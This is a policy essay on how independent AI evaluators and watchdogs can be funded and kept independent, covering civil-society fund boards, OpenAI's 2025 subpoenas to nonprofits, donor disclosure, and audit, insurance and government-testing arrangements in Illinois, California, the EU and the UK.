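Excluding companies from an AI fund's board would remove one of the problems in these cases, but it would not by itself bring in the people most affected. A professional campaigner for workers' rights may know little about how software monitors warehouse staff. A fund could reserve some seats for people with direct experience. It could also pay them for their time, since a large charity can lend an employee to a board more easily than a warehouse worker can take unpaid leave.

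FSC's voting rules have also not changed who pays its examiners. Logging companies pay the private firms that certify their forests, much as the Gujarat plants paid their auditors. Earthsight reports that members voted in 2017 to investigate threats to the system's integrity, and that a report commissioned by FSC later acknowledged the danger of companies paying their own certifiers. FSC discussed the problem in 2021 but left it unresolved, citing higher costs and fear that fewer companies would take part. An AI fund's founding rules should therefore require that examiners be paid independently of the developers they examine, because a balanced board may never agree to add this requirement later.

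### Civil society's own interests

Civil society groups also have interests of their own. Unions want to protect jobs, research organisations want grants, and campaign groups need supporters who think their cause is urgent. A board member from a privacy group may honestly believe that privacy is the most neglected risk in AI, and the group will also benefit if the fund agrees.

A board drawn from different kinds of organisation can be less varied than it looks if those organisations share a donor. A consumer group, a union project and a rights organisation might each nominate a member, for example, while all three get half their income from the same foundation. Candidates should therefore name their employer's largest donors, and the fund could limit the number of seats held by people whose employers share a major donor.

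*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, who warn that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about AI risk. They fear an ideological "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny. The paper says that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify, and it calls for more research.

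The paper argues that independent evaluation should cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes, and should examine the companies that use AI as well as those that build it. It was written by people who work for evaluation organisations, which could gain a larger market from such a change. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, and there is a good case for covering more kinds of harm. But it shows why a fund can't solve the problem by looking for experts without opinions. If everyone with a strong belief about AI had to withdraw, hardly anyone who understood the subject could serve.

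It would be better for the board to debate which questions matter but have no influence over the findings. The paper suggests that evaluators record their question, methods and the evidence they need before testing begins, and explain any later changes. Their reports would separate planned tests from further exploration. It would then be harder for an evaluator who expected to find a dangerous ability to search through many results and report only the alarming ones, and one who expected the model to be safe couldn't quietly drop a planned test that went badly.

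The board could also divide part of the budget among its groups. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint evaluation lead the work on at least one category of harm, including how to measure it. Suppose a fund has $40 million for assessments and three groups on its board. Each group could direct $5 million to questions it chose, and the whole board could allocate the other $25 million. The rights group could pay for a study of bias in hiring even if everyone else cared more about cyberattacks, but no group could direct more than an eighth of the money on its own.

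### Who gets to run the tests

A board could be balanced between unions, scientists and campaigners and still come entirely from a few rich countries. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) reserves half of each chamber's votes, and half its board seats, for members from the global South. It also gives these members priority for financial help to attend its assembly.

Seats alone would not be enough in AI. Adan and colleagues also studied three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes, using published reports to record what each of the ten members did. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute created new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and labelled test data in Kiswahili. Its staff co-authored the final report. But Singapore and the UK led the exercise, the tests ran on a lead institute's platform, and there is no record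 of Kenya running a model itself.

The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network had no Indian member. Adan and colleagues can't show that the division of work caused these errors, but the people best placed to notice them had little control over the scoring.

Low income doesn't fully explain who ran the tests, because Canada's role was similar to Kenya's. Either country may have chosen to specialise, and the published reports may leave out some of what they did. The sample is also small, with only three exercises. The study is therefore better evidence that a country can take part without having control than that anyone deliberately excluded Kenya.

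Besides reserving board seats, a civil-society fund could pay for computing and a permanent team in Nairobi, and require common access terms to cover that team as well as evaluators in London and San Francisco. This would cost more than flying a Kenyan board member to four meetings a year, but the team could rerun a test when a developer released a new model.

### Breadth and technical skill

The more groups a board represents, the fewer seats it has for people who understand AI evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites a survey in which respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. A board without that expertise might be impressed by a polished proposal for a useless test, or accept whatever the chief executive recommended.

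However, many of the people with the right skills have worked for developers or hope to, so a board chosen mainly for expertise could easily end up too close to the companies. Most of a board's work also doesn't require knowing how to test a model. A union official can judge whether an evaluator has a conflict of interest, whether the budget is reasonable, and whether a developer's excuse for delay is plausible.

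An AI fund could divide the work between experts and its board, as the Health Effects Institute does. A technical committee would rank the evaluators for each job, and the board could reject the committee's choice because of a conflict of interest or an unfair process, but could not nominate another evaluator itself. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* similarly proposes an allocation committee with fixed terms and rules on recusal. Developers and evaluators could give this committee technical advice but not vote on awards.

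The committee could still dominate a board that doesn't understand the committee's reasons. FSC's board can appoint technical advisers who have no vote. An AI fund's board should have the money to hire advisers who don't depend on the committee or the chief executive. Two or three board members should also know enough about evaluation to tell when an expert is avoiding a question. The committee needs people who know the places where companies use AI. A specialist in cyberattacks may be no better than a layperson at judging whether a test of a medical chatbot resembles what happens in a rural clinic.

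## How do critical watchdogs stay funded under pressure?

Watchdogs need different sources of funding from evaluators. A neutral fund can charge developers for evaluations because they get something in return, such as a credible report to show customers. A watchdog offers them nothing comparable, and a developer asked to pay for a campaign against its own plans would probably leave the fund. But a watchdog doesn't need developers' consent to do its work. It can use public filings and conversations with former employees, so a developer that dislikes its reports can't punish it by withdrawing access. The developer can still use lawyers and lobbyists. In 2025, OpenAI sent legal demands to at least seven nonprofits, most of them critics of its plans.

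### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the rival developer xAI, sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers used the case to send subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to groups that were not parties to it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the campaign group Ekō among the recipients.

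In August 2025 OpenAI sent one 15-page subpoena to The Midas Project, a watchdog, and another to its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, personally. The project had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI's history and organised an open letter about the company's restructuring that drew more than 10,000 signatures. Its income the previous year was under $75,000.

Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. It had also worked on SB 53, a California bill, now law, that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home as he sat down to dinner.

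*OpenAI #15*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reproduces the nine requests in the Encode subpoena. Five concerned links with Musk, and two of those also covered Meta and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth was about attempts to buy OpenAI. The remaining three went much further and asked for:

- the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with dates and amounts
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or possible changes to it
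- all documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports his argument that Encode's support for Musk and incomplete disclosure of its funding raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". He called subpoenas routine in litigation and said lawyers normally start with broad wording, then negotiate what the other side will produce. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

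Kwon gave a similar reason for the subpoena to The Midas Project, saying it was newly formed and was backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Johnston replied that the project was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, Futurism reports.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk was funding Encode. Even asking for a full donor list made some sense, because Musk could have given through another charity without Encode knowing. The request about SB 53 is much harder to defend. OpenAI was trying to change the bill, and while the state was still debating it, OpenAI asked for Encode's whole file on it, not just material on links to Musk. Encode also didn't need Musk's money to oppose the restructuring. As Mowshowitz points out, an AI safety group could be expected to object to a plan that he thought would take away much of the OpenAI nonprofit's control.

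Encode objected formally and said it would hand over nothing because Musk didn't fund it. Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Johnston received legal advice that he didn't have to produce every document, and he avoided handing over the full set. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

The courts dealt mainly with a related dispute over evidence about Musk's offer to buy OpenAI. A judge had let the company seek this evidence, but said in August that the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge then blocked further evidence-gathering on the offer and any role Meta had in it. This didn't settle what Encode or The Midas Project had to produce, and the Future of Life Institute received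 its subpoena more than a month later. Kwon wrote in October 2025 that the period for gathering evidence had closed, so the question seems to have lapsed without a ruling.

Musk has since lost at trial. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its nonprofit commitments (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Bloomberg Law reports that the case is going to appeal. If an appeals court revived it, the two sides might start collecting evidence again.

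### What the subpoenas cost

Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin estimated that this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, a large sum for a group of three. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that searching the records and answering the subpoena in detail would be expensive, and that asking a court to cancel it would cost just as much. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

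Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. We have only Johnston's account of this, and a one-person nonprofit that accuses large companies of misconduct might have struggled to get insurance anyway. But if he is right, a subpoena can leave a watchdog unable to get insurance even if it never has to hand over any documents.

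The demands also put confidential sources at risk. The Midas Project's report drew on private conversations with former OpenAI employees, and full compliance would have given OpenAI records of those conversations. A former employee who knows this may decide not to talk to a watchdog.

Neither Field nor Goldman reports that any of the groups lost a donor. Calvin's account of the subpoena spread widely online, and OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". SB 53 became law, and the subpoenas did not silence Encode or The Midas Project. These cases may not be typical, however, because a group that gave in to such pressure would have little reason to tell a journalist. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation pointed to a different harm, that people ended up discussing the subpoenas instead of the restructuring.

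### Refusing corporate money

The AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy and the industry's effects on society, has refused donations from companies since mid-2022. It relies on grants from foundations, which it names on its website. It says these grants generally support its broad goals rather than particular projects, and that no funder may dictate its research or influence its findings.

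The rule is easy to check against a list of donors, and it prevents developers from threatening to withdraw funding. It is simpler than METR's rule, which depends on who employs a donor. It also makes AI Now rely more heavily on foundations, although they have supported it from the beginning. Luminate's *The AI Now Institute* lists a 2017 grant of $1.5 million over 44 months, or about $410,000 a year. AI Now says its funders don't influence it, which may well be true, but outsiders can't verify this.

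### The Humanity AI coalition

In October 2025, ten US foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Packard and the Omidyar Network, launched the Humanity AI coalition and pledged $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes its aim as reducing wealthy AI developers' control over the technology. The pledge averages $100 million a year, which would be a lot for a field in which The Midas Project ran on less than $75,000.

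Watchdogs will receive only part of the funding. The MacArthur Foundation says the money will support work on the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. According to Granted, a website for grant seekers, each foundation will keep making its own grants and also pay into a shared fund.

The shared fund has started small. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) dates the first awards, worth $8 million, to 12 May 2026. The Ford Foundation's version of the announcement lists ten grants of $500,000 each and $3 million for a project that will hold discussions in libraries about how participants want their communities to use AI. The fund promised another $10 million through an open call that summer. The awards and the open call together come to less than 4% of the pledge, though the foundations' separate grants could account for much more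 of it.

Recipients of the $500,000 grants include AI Now, the industry-founded Partnership on AI, and TechEquity, which campaigns to hold the technology industry accountable. Other grants went to journalism, education and the arts. None of the seven nonprofits that reported subpoenas is on the list, although one of the ten foundations may support some of them separately. This broad coalition can therefore do a lot of good without helping the groups that developers are most likely to sue.

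The announcement names the ten founding foundations but not the people who choose the grants, and mentions no seats for outsiders. The coalition therefore isn't a fund with a civil-society board as described in the previous section. It could move closer to one by giving some votes to people from unions and consumer groups that don't receive its money.

### Small donations and membership

A watchdog could avoid relying on foundations by asking the public for money. If one in 20 of the 10,000 people who signed The Midas Project's letter gave $10 a month, the project would receive $60,000 a year, most of its previous annual budget. With 500 small donors, no single one could threaten the project by leaving, and OpenAI would find it hard to portray the project as a front for Musk.

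Donations from individuals rarely cover emergencies. For a group that raises $60,000 a year this way, a $30,000 legal bill would use up half the year's donations. Collecting money from hundreds of people also takes time that a group with one employee doesn't have, and each month some donors will cancel.

Alarming appeals may sway small donors more than foundations. An appeal about an imminent catastrophe will probably raise more money than one about the wording of a company's charter, even if the charter matters more that year. Some watchdogs could pay basic salaries from membership income and fund slower research with foundation grants, so that neither group of funders decides everything they work on.

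### Restricted grants and general support

A restricted grant pays for a particular project, and the recipient can't spend it on anything else without the donor's permission. General operating support can pay for whatever the organisation needs, including rent, accountants and lawyers. The difference matters most when something unexpected happens.

A watchdog might have $600,000 a year, of which $500,000 is restricted to a study of AI in hiring. Rent and administration use $70,000 of the other $100,000. One subpoena that costs $30,000 to fight would use up the rest. If a second one cost as much, the watchdog couldn't pay its lawyers, even with several hundred thousand dollars of restricted money in the bank. If half its income were unrestricted, it could fight both subpoenas and have $170,000 left after rent and administration.

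On 9 November 2026 the Ford Foundation (2026) promised to put at least half of its yearly programme grant budget into general support lasting three to five years. From 2028 it will also spend 5% of that budget on strengthening the organisations it funds, including their legal support and digital security. Some of this money will go through networks that provide such services to groups Ford doesn't otherwise fund.

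Longer grants also give a watchdog time to publish something its funder dislikes before it has to ask for more money, though a watchdog with a three-year grant still knows when the money will run out. Ford's promise covers its whole portfolio and doesn't guarantee anything to AI watchdogs in particular.

Restricted grants have advantages too. A donor who pays for a specific report can see whether it appeared and whether it was any good, while general support can keep a weak organisation going for years. Ford says a decade of its own grantmaking data shows that organisations do their best work with flexible funding over several years. But Ford has an interest in judging its own programme favourably, and it probably chose strong organisations for it. Still, a funder that wants a watchdog to survive a lawsuit has to give it some money it can spend on legal costs.

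### Should watchdogs name their donors?

Readers need to know who pays a watchdog for the same reason they need to know who pays an evaluator. If Musk were secretly paying for a campaign against OpenAI, the public and OpenAI would both be right to care. Kwon's strongest argument was that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Encode could have answered much of that argument before anyone went to court by publishing a list of its major donors.

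Once donors are disclosed, a developer also knows whom to pressure. A foundation with billions of dollars can cope with an angry call from OpenAI, but an engineer who hopes to work there, or an investor who does business with it, may decide not to give. OpenAI asked for amounts and dates as well as names, which would have shown how much Encode depended on each donor and perhaps when its money would run out.

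US law gives donors some protection. Mowshowitz argues, in what he calls an amateur analysis, that several of OpenAI's requests conflicted with the constitutional right of association. He cites *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state the names of their major donors. OpenAI is a private company seeking evidence for a lawsuit, so a court might weigh its requests differently. No judge appears to have ruled on Encode's objection, so other watchdogs can't cite it as a precedent.

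A reasonable compromise would be for a watchdog to name every donor who provides more than, say, 5% of its income, and keep the rest private. For a group with an income of $600,000 a year, the threshold would be $30,000. A donor below it has little power over the group, so readers lose little by not knowing the name. Someone could still split a large gift among several friends or charities to stay under the limit. An independent accountant could check the full list in confidence each year and certify that no developer, or person controlling one, had given money directly. That wouldn't rule out every hidden gift, but it would give a judge a narrower option than ordering the watchdog to give a developer the whole list.

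### Answering to a few foundations

A watchdog that refuses corporate money and relies on grants may still depend on powerful patrons. Voters can't remove a foundation's trustees, and a group that needs Ford or MacArthur to renew its grant has a reason to study what interests that foundation. If ten foundations agree on their priorities, a group that all ten find unimportant has few other sources of funding. A single patron can matter even more, as with SaferAI's reliance on Jaan Tallinn.

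Defenders of foundation money can answer that most foundations don't sell AI models and lose little when a watchdog criticises one. Ten foundations with separate grant programmes are also much better than one, since a group that Mellon rejects can still apply to MacArthur. These replies work better against the charge that foundations buy findings than against the charge that they choose which subjects get studied, because a foundation can let grantees write whatever they like and still never fund anyone who would criticise foundations.

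Foundations also have financial interests. Ford has an endowment of $18 billion, and a portfolio that large probably includes shares in companies such as Microsoft and Google. The conflict is weaker than that of a donor whose fortune depends on Anthropic, because a diversified endowment depends little on any single developer. Foundations could easily publish their holdings in AI developers alongside their grants to watchdogs.

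### Shared legal defence and bridging money

A separate intermediary fund for watchdogs could pay for what small groups can't afford alone. It should take no money from developers, because they would then be paying for their own critics' legal defense. The fund could keep a law firm on call, so that anyone who received demands like those sent to Tyler Johnston would know within a day which ones they could refuse. It could also cover some costs that insurers won't.

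One developer can subpoena many groups at once, so the fund would need enough money for several cases. At $30,000 each, seven subpoenas would cost $210,000. If 50 watchdogs each paid $2,000 a year, they would raise only $100,000, and $2,000 is already a noticeable sum for a group the size of The Midas Project. Foundations would have to supply most of the money. A lawsuit that went to trial could cost far more than a subpoena, so the fund should cap spending on each case so that one defendant couldn't exhaust it.

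The fund would also have to decide whom to defend. It could require members to check facts and ask companies for comment before publishing, and defend any member that had done so, whatever its views. This would protect unpopular critics even if the board disagreed with them, and make the fund less likely to pay for defending a watchdog that had published a false accusation without checking it.

Bridging money would help watchdogs that lose funding after a controversial report. A group that lost a $300,000 grant this way could receive $150,000 to keep the same staff for six months while it looked for another donor. Few small groups have large enough reserves to do this themselves. The support should last for a fixed period, because a group may also lose its grant for doing poor work.

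A shared fund could also become a target. The San Francisco Foundation, itself a funder, received a subpoena, and a fund that held the donor lists and legal files of 50 watchdogs would be far more useful to a hostile developer than any one of them. The fund should collect as little information as it can and leave donor lists with the watchdogs. Lawyers should hold the case files separately from the grantmaking staff, so that a demand for the fund's grant records wouldn't expose a watchdog's confidential sources.

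## Could legal audits, insurers or the state replace civil-society money?

Laws can require AI developers to undergo audits, insurers can examine the companies they cover, and governments can test models themselves. Each could take over some of the work that charitable money pays for now, and a law can also force a developer to open its records, which no charity can do. But the first audit laws let developers choose and pay their auditors, insurers look mainly at losses they might have to cover, and governments can change a testing body's priorities or cut its budget. Some scrutiny would therefore still need independent money.

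### Required audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The requirement covers companies that develop the most computing-intensive models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Under a pre-signing version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it has met its legal duties, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must be given all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's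 published documents, although the developer can insist that the auditor read them on site and take no notes.

The right to see documents is a big improvement on the voluntary agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the developer decides what to share. The payment rule achieves less, because the bill's audit rules don't require auditor rotation, re-checks of audits, or assignment of auditors by someone other than the developer. Developers can therefore shop for a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's plants could.

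The audit also has a narrow purpose, which is to check whether a developer follows its own framework. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and can recommend improvements to how it complies, but doesn't have to test a model or decide whether the framework is good enough. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass even if its models were dangerous.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify the redactions. Under the same version of the bill, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law might never see the passages they most need.

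Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer with $70 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes, so the damage to its reputation from a bad audit would probably cost it more than the fine.

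The federal government may also challenge the Illinois law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement could make the law more vulnerable than the AI safety laws of California and New York, which the federal government hasn't challenged. If evaluators gave up their donors because they expected a steady income from Illinois audits, a successful challenge could leave them without either source of money.

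### California's rules for auditors

California has the opposite arrangement from Illinois. It will designate and register auditors, but it doesn't require developers to hire them.

SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations". These bodies can charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. They can't depend on those companies operationally or let the companies control their conclusions. Each year, they must report any funding changes that affect their independence, which would help the public notice when one client or donor became dominant.

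An earlier version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by models that a private body had certified. Developers would have had a strong reason to find a lenient certifier. Under the enacted law, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Developers therefore have less reason to volunteer for an audit, but also less reason to shop for a favourable one.

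The companion law, AB 1405, has more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. From 2029, anyone who carries out an audit that a developer needs to comply with California law must be on a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the main restrictions:

- Auditors can't examine a company if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count.
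- They can't audit systems or controls that they helped to design or run.
- Former employees must wait 12 months before auditing work for which they had significant responsibility.
- Nobody can seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.

A firm like Accenture, which helps to sell Anthropic's tools, could have difficulty meeting the first rule, but the state would have to decide whether that relationship impairs the firm's judgment. The last rule is weaker than in earlier versions, which banned auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law allows an auditor to apply for a job with the developer days after signing a favourable report.

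Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. This is reasonable because those rules are detailed and a state board already enforces them, but it may give large accounting firms an advantage over small nonprofits.

The law limits registration fees to the reasonable cost of running the system, so they won't pay for audits or help new auditors start. Someone else will have to fund the training and test development an organisation needs before it can earn audit fees.

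### Federal, European and voluntary commitments

The FRONTIER Act, the US House bill on licensed verifiers, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers. The bill was introduced in July 2026 and was still a proposal in October.

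The European Union relies partly on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to let independent outside evaluators assess models that pose the most serious risks. They can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also lets developers benefit from the shortage. Donors who pay to train evaluators would make this exception harder to use.

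The White House accord of September 2026, in which companies pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, is the weakest of these commitments. Because it is voluntary, an evaluator can't use it to demand documents, and a company can choose a friendly evaluator and claim to have kept its pledge.

### How strict should auditors' independence be?

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter safeguards than most of these laws. Its contributors come from AVERI, METR, Apollo, an AI insurer and other organisations, so some of them could gain from a larger market for audits, though their proposals would also restrict what they could do in it.

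The paper would bar a lead auditor from owning any direct equity in the company under audit. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them, because many qualified people hold shares they can't quickly sell. Recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions but couldn't lead the audit.

A lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who owns shares and does the important work. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, as Illinois will require. A signature makes one person responsible, but it doesn't help much if that person can't judge the subcontractor's analysis. It would be safer to extend the ban on owning shares to anyone who writes a conclusion, and let shareholders on the team supply only facts that someone else can check.

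*Frontier AI Auditing* also says that audit firms should avoid depending heavily on any client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees coming from one client. An AI auditor that got 15% of its income from each of three developers would need to find the other 55% elsewhere. With a 10% limit, it would need to find 70%. A large accounting firm could easily meet either limit because AI audits would be a tiny part of its business, but it may also want to sell consulting to the same developers. A specialist nonprofit would probably need donors or many smaller clients, so strict rules on fees could increase the need for charitable money.

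The paper recommends that, in the longer term, auditors stop depending on direct payment by the companies they audit, and it calls for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Illinois and California both passed laws in 2026 that allow such payment.

The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB after accounting scandals such as Enron's, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. A similar body for AI could re-examine audits and withdraw accreditation from careless audit firms. This would supply some of the checking that worked in Gujarat. But it wouldn't remove the original conflict of interest, because listed companies still hire their own auditors under the PCAOB model.

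### Could insurers pay for the scrutiny?

The Institute for Law & AI argues that developers shouldn't be able to hire their own evaluators and should instead be required to carry liability insurance. Insurers would assess the risks and back their assessments with their own capital.

Suppose a developer has to buy $1 billion of cover. Its insurer puts the chance of a claim for the full amount at 1 in 1,000 each year, so the expected cost is $1 million a year. If the real chance is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $10 million a year. An insurer that might be making this mistake has good reason to spend a few million dollars on a thorough evaluation. An auditor who makes the same mistake may lose some reputation but still collects the fee.

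A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would take on the risk. If no developer could operate without insurance, insurers could also require documents and tests before selling it. This would give them more power over access than donors have.

Car insurance is the most encouraging precedent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US nonprofit funded by car insurers, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings for buyers to compare. Carmakers neither choose nor pay the institute. Insurers save money when safer cars lead to fewer or smaller claims, and they share the cost of the tests, so no insurer has to pay alone for information that its competitors could use for free.

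The crash-testers also have two advantages over AI evaluators. They can buy a car from a dealer and test it without the manufacturer's help, whereas an evaluator can do something similar only with a released model, not with one that a company uses only internally. Car insurers also see a huge number of claims every year, so they can check whether cars that do well in tests protect people on the road. AI insurers have no comparable record of major accidents.

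This makes rare disasters hard to price. If the true chance of a claim is 1 in 100 each year, an insurer that charges far too little still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Meanwhile, it would look more successful than its careful competitors and could take their customers. Its managers might retire before anyone discovered the mistake.

Insurance also works less well for the largest disasters, because the insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. If an accident caused $100 billion of damage, the insurer in the example would pay only $1 billion. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 100 each year, society's expected loss would be $1 billion a year and the insurer's would be $10 million. The insurer would have no direct financial reason to care about the other 99%. A higher legal minimum for coverage would help, but only if insurers had enough capital to pay. US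 law deals with nuclear accidents by requiring private insurance, adding a second layer of coverage that reactor operators share, and capping total liability. A similar scheme might be possible for AI, but the public would bear any losses above the cap.

Some insurers may not want to cover AI risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that insurers have asked governments to approve exclusions for AI and urges governments to decide quickly. If insurers can exclude AI from ordinary policies, developers and their customers may have to buy specialised cover, which could encourage careful testing. But if nobody will sell that cover at a reasonable price, a strict insurance requirement would effectively ban some models. A government unwilling to impose a ban might provide the insurance itself, in which case insurers' capital would no longer be at risk.

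Insurers also have little reason to examine harms that don't lead to successful claims. A biased hiring system could cost its developer a lot in court, while a gradual loss of privacy might cost it almost nothing. Even when an insurer finds a problem, it may keep the details confidential because they help it set prices. Insurers chose to publish the crash-test ratings, but a law on AI insurance should require them to publish their findings from the beginning.

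### Could the state do it?

Governments can pay for more evaluation than any existing charity in this field. The UK AI Security Institute's yearly budget is larger than all of METR's recent funding commitments combined. The institute can also combine its tests with classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, which a nonprofit would struggle to obtain.

But the institute depends on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, because no British law requires developers to provide access. A developer that dislikes the institute's findings could share less next time.

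Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses access. The Commission's AI Office also hires outside evaluators such as METR, so the developer doesn't choose the evaluator.

Public contracts haven't removed the need for donors, however. Founders Pledge pays for some of the work that supports the same office. This may be a sensible way to help a regulator get started, but it also lets a donor influence which parts of the regulator's work get done first.

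Politicians can change what a public body looks for. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. Concentrating on security can be reasonable for a small team, but setting bias aside made independent money more important, because developers' reports already covered that subject unevenly.

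Direct political control is a greater risk in the United States. *Slaughter*, one of the Supreme Court decisions that worry the Federation of American Scientists, concerns the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A long fixed term for an agency's head would therefore offer less protection than it once did. Publishing test methods and results would help, because outsiders could at least see whether the agency had treated companies differently.

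Government funding can fall even when no one disputes the findings. When the US Environmental Protection Agency's core grant to the Health Effects Institute shrank, the institute still had its industry sponsors. An evaluator funded entirely by government contracts would have no other income if they were cut, and developers' fees would be the easiest replacement.

A government can also have its own reasons to want a reassuring result. It may use a developer's models in its offices or armed forces, or hope the company will build data centres in the country. A ministry that has just signed a large contract with OpenAI would be embarrassed by a report critical of OpenAI's models, so it shouldn't be the only body deciding whether the public sees the report.

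### Which work would still need independent money

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | Who can compel access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The state, by enforcing the law |
| California's designated verifiers | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer, from a state list | Nobody under SB 813 |
| White House accord | The companies decide | The companies decide | Nobody |
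| Compulsory insurance (proposed) | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer, as a condition of cover |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The government | Nobody |
| European AI Office | Taxpayers, with some help from donors | The European Commission | The European Commission |
| Civil-society fund (proposed) | Developers and donors | The fund | The fund, if developers sign its contract |

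Legally required audits are best suited to routine checks of confidential records. Developers can afford them, and charities shouldn't have to pay to confirm that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has followed its own safety framework. Illinois could fix the biggest weakness in its law by having an independent body assign the auditor and pass on the developer's payment. A civil-society fund could be that body, and a developer that left the fund would then be breaking the law.

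Insurers could take over much of the testing for common, measurable losses, such as when customer-service agents give away refunds or coding tools delete a client's data. Companies will probably file enough such claims for insurers to learn which tests predict them. Governments are best suited to examinations that need classified information and to emergencies that require someone to demand access within hours.

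None of these arrangements suits watchdogs. An insurer gains little from a report on a company's broken promises, and a government may be the target of the criticism. Insurers and governments also have little reason to fund research on harms that courts won't compensate and ministers don't want to discuss. New tests also need independent money at first, because auditors and insurers usually want a method that already works.

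Someone also has to check the official examiners. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality. Of the four, donors have the least conflict of interest, as long as they don't own shares in developers. If ten-person teams at three developers cost about $28 million a year, repeating a fifth of their work would cost about $5.6 million, which donors could afford. But the team repeating the work would need the same legal right to see the records as the first team, and the Illinois bill gives that right only to the auditor the developer hires.
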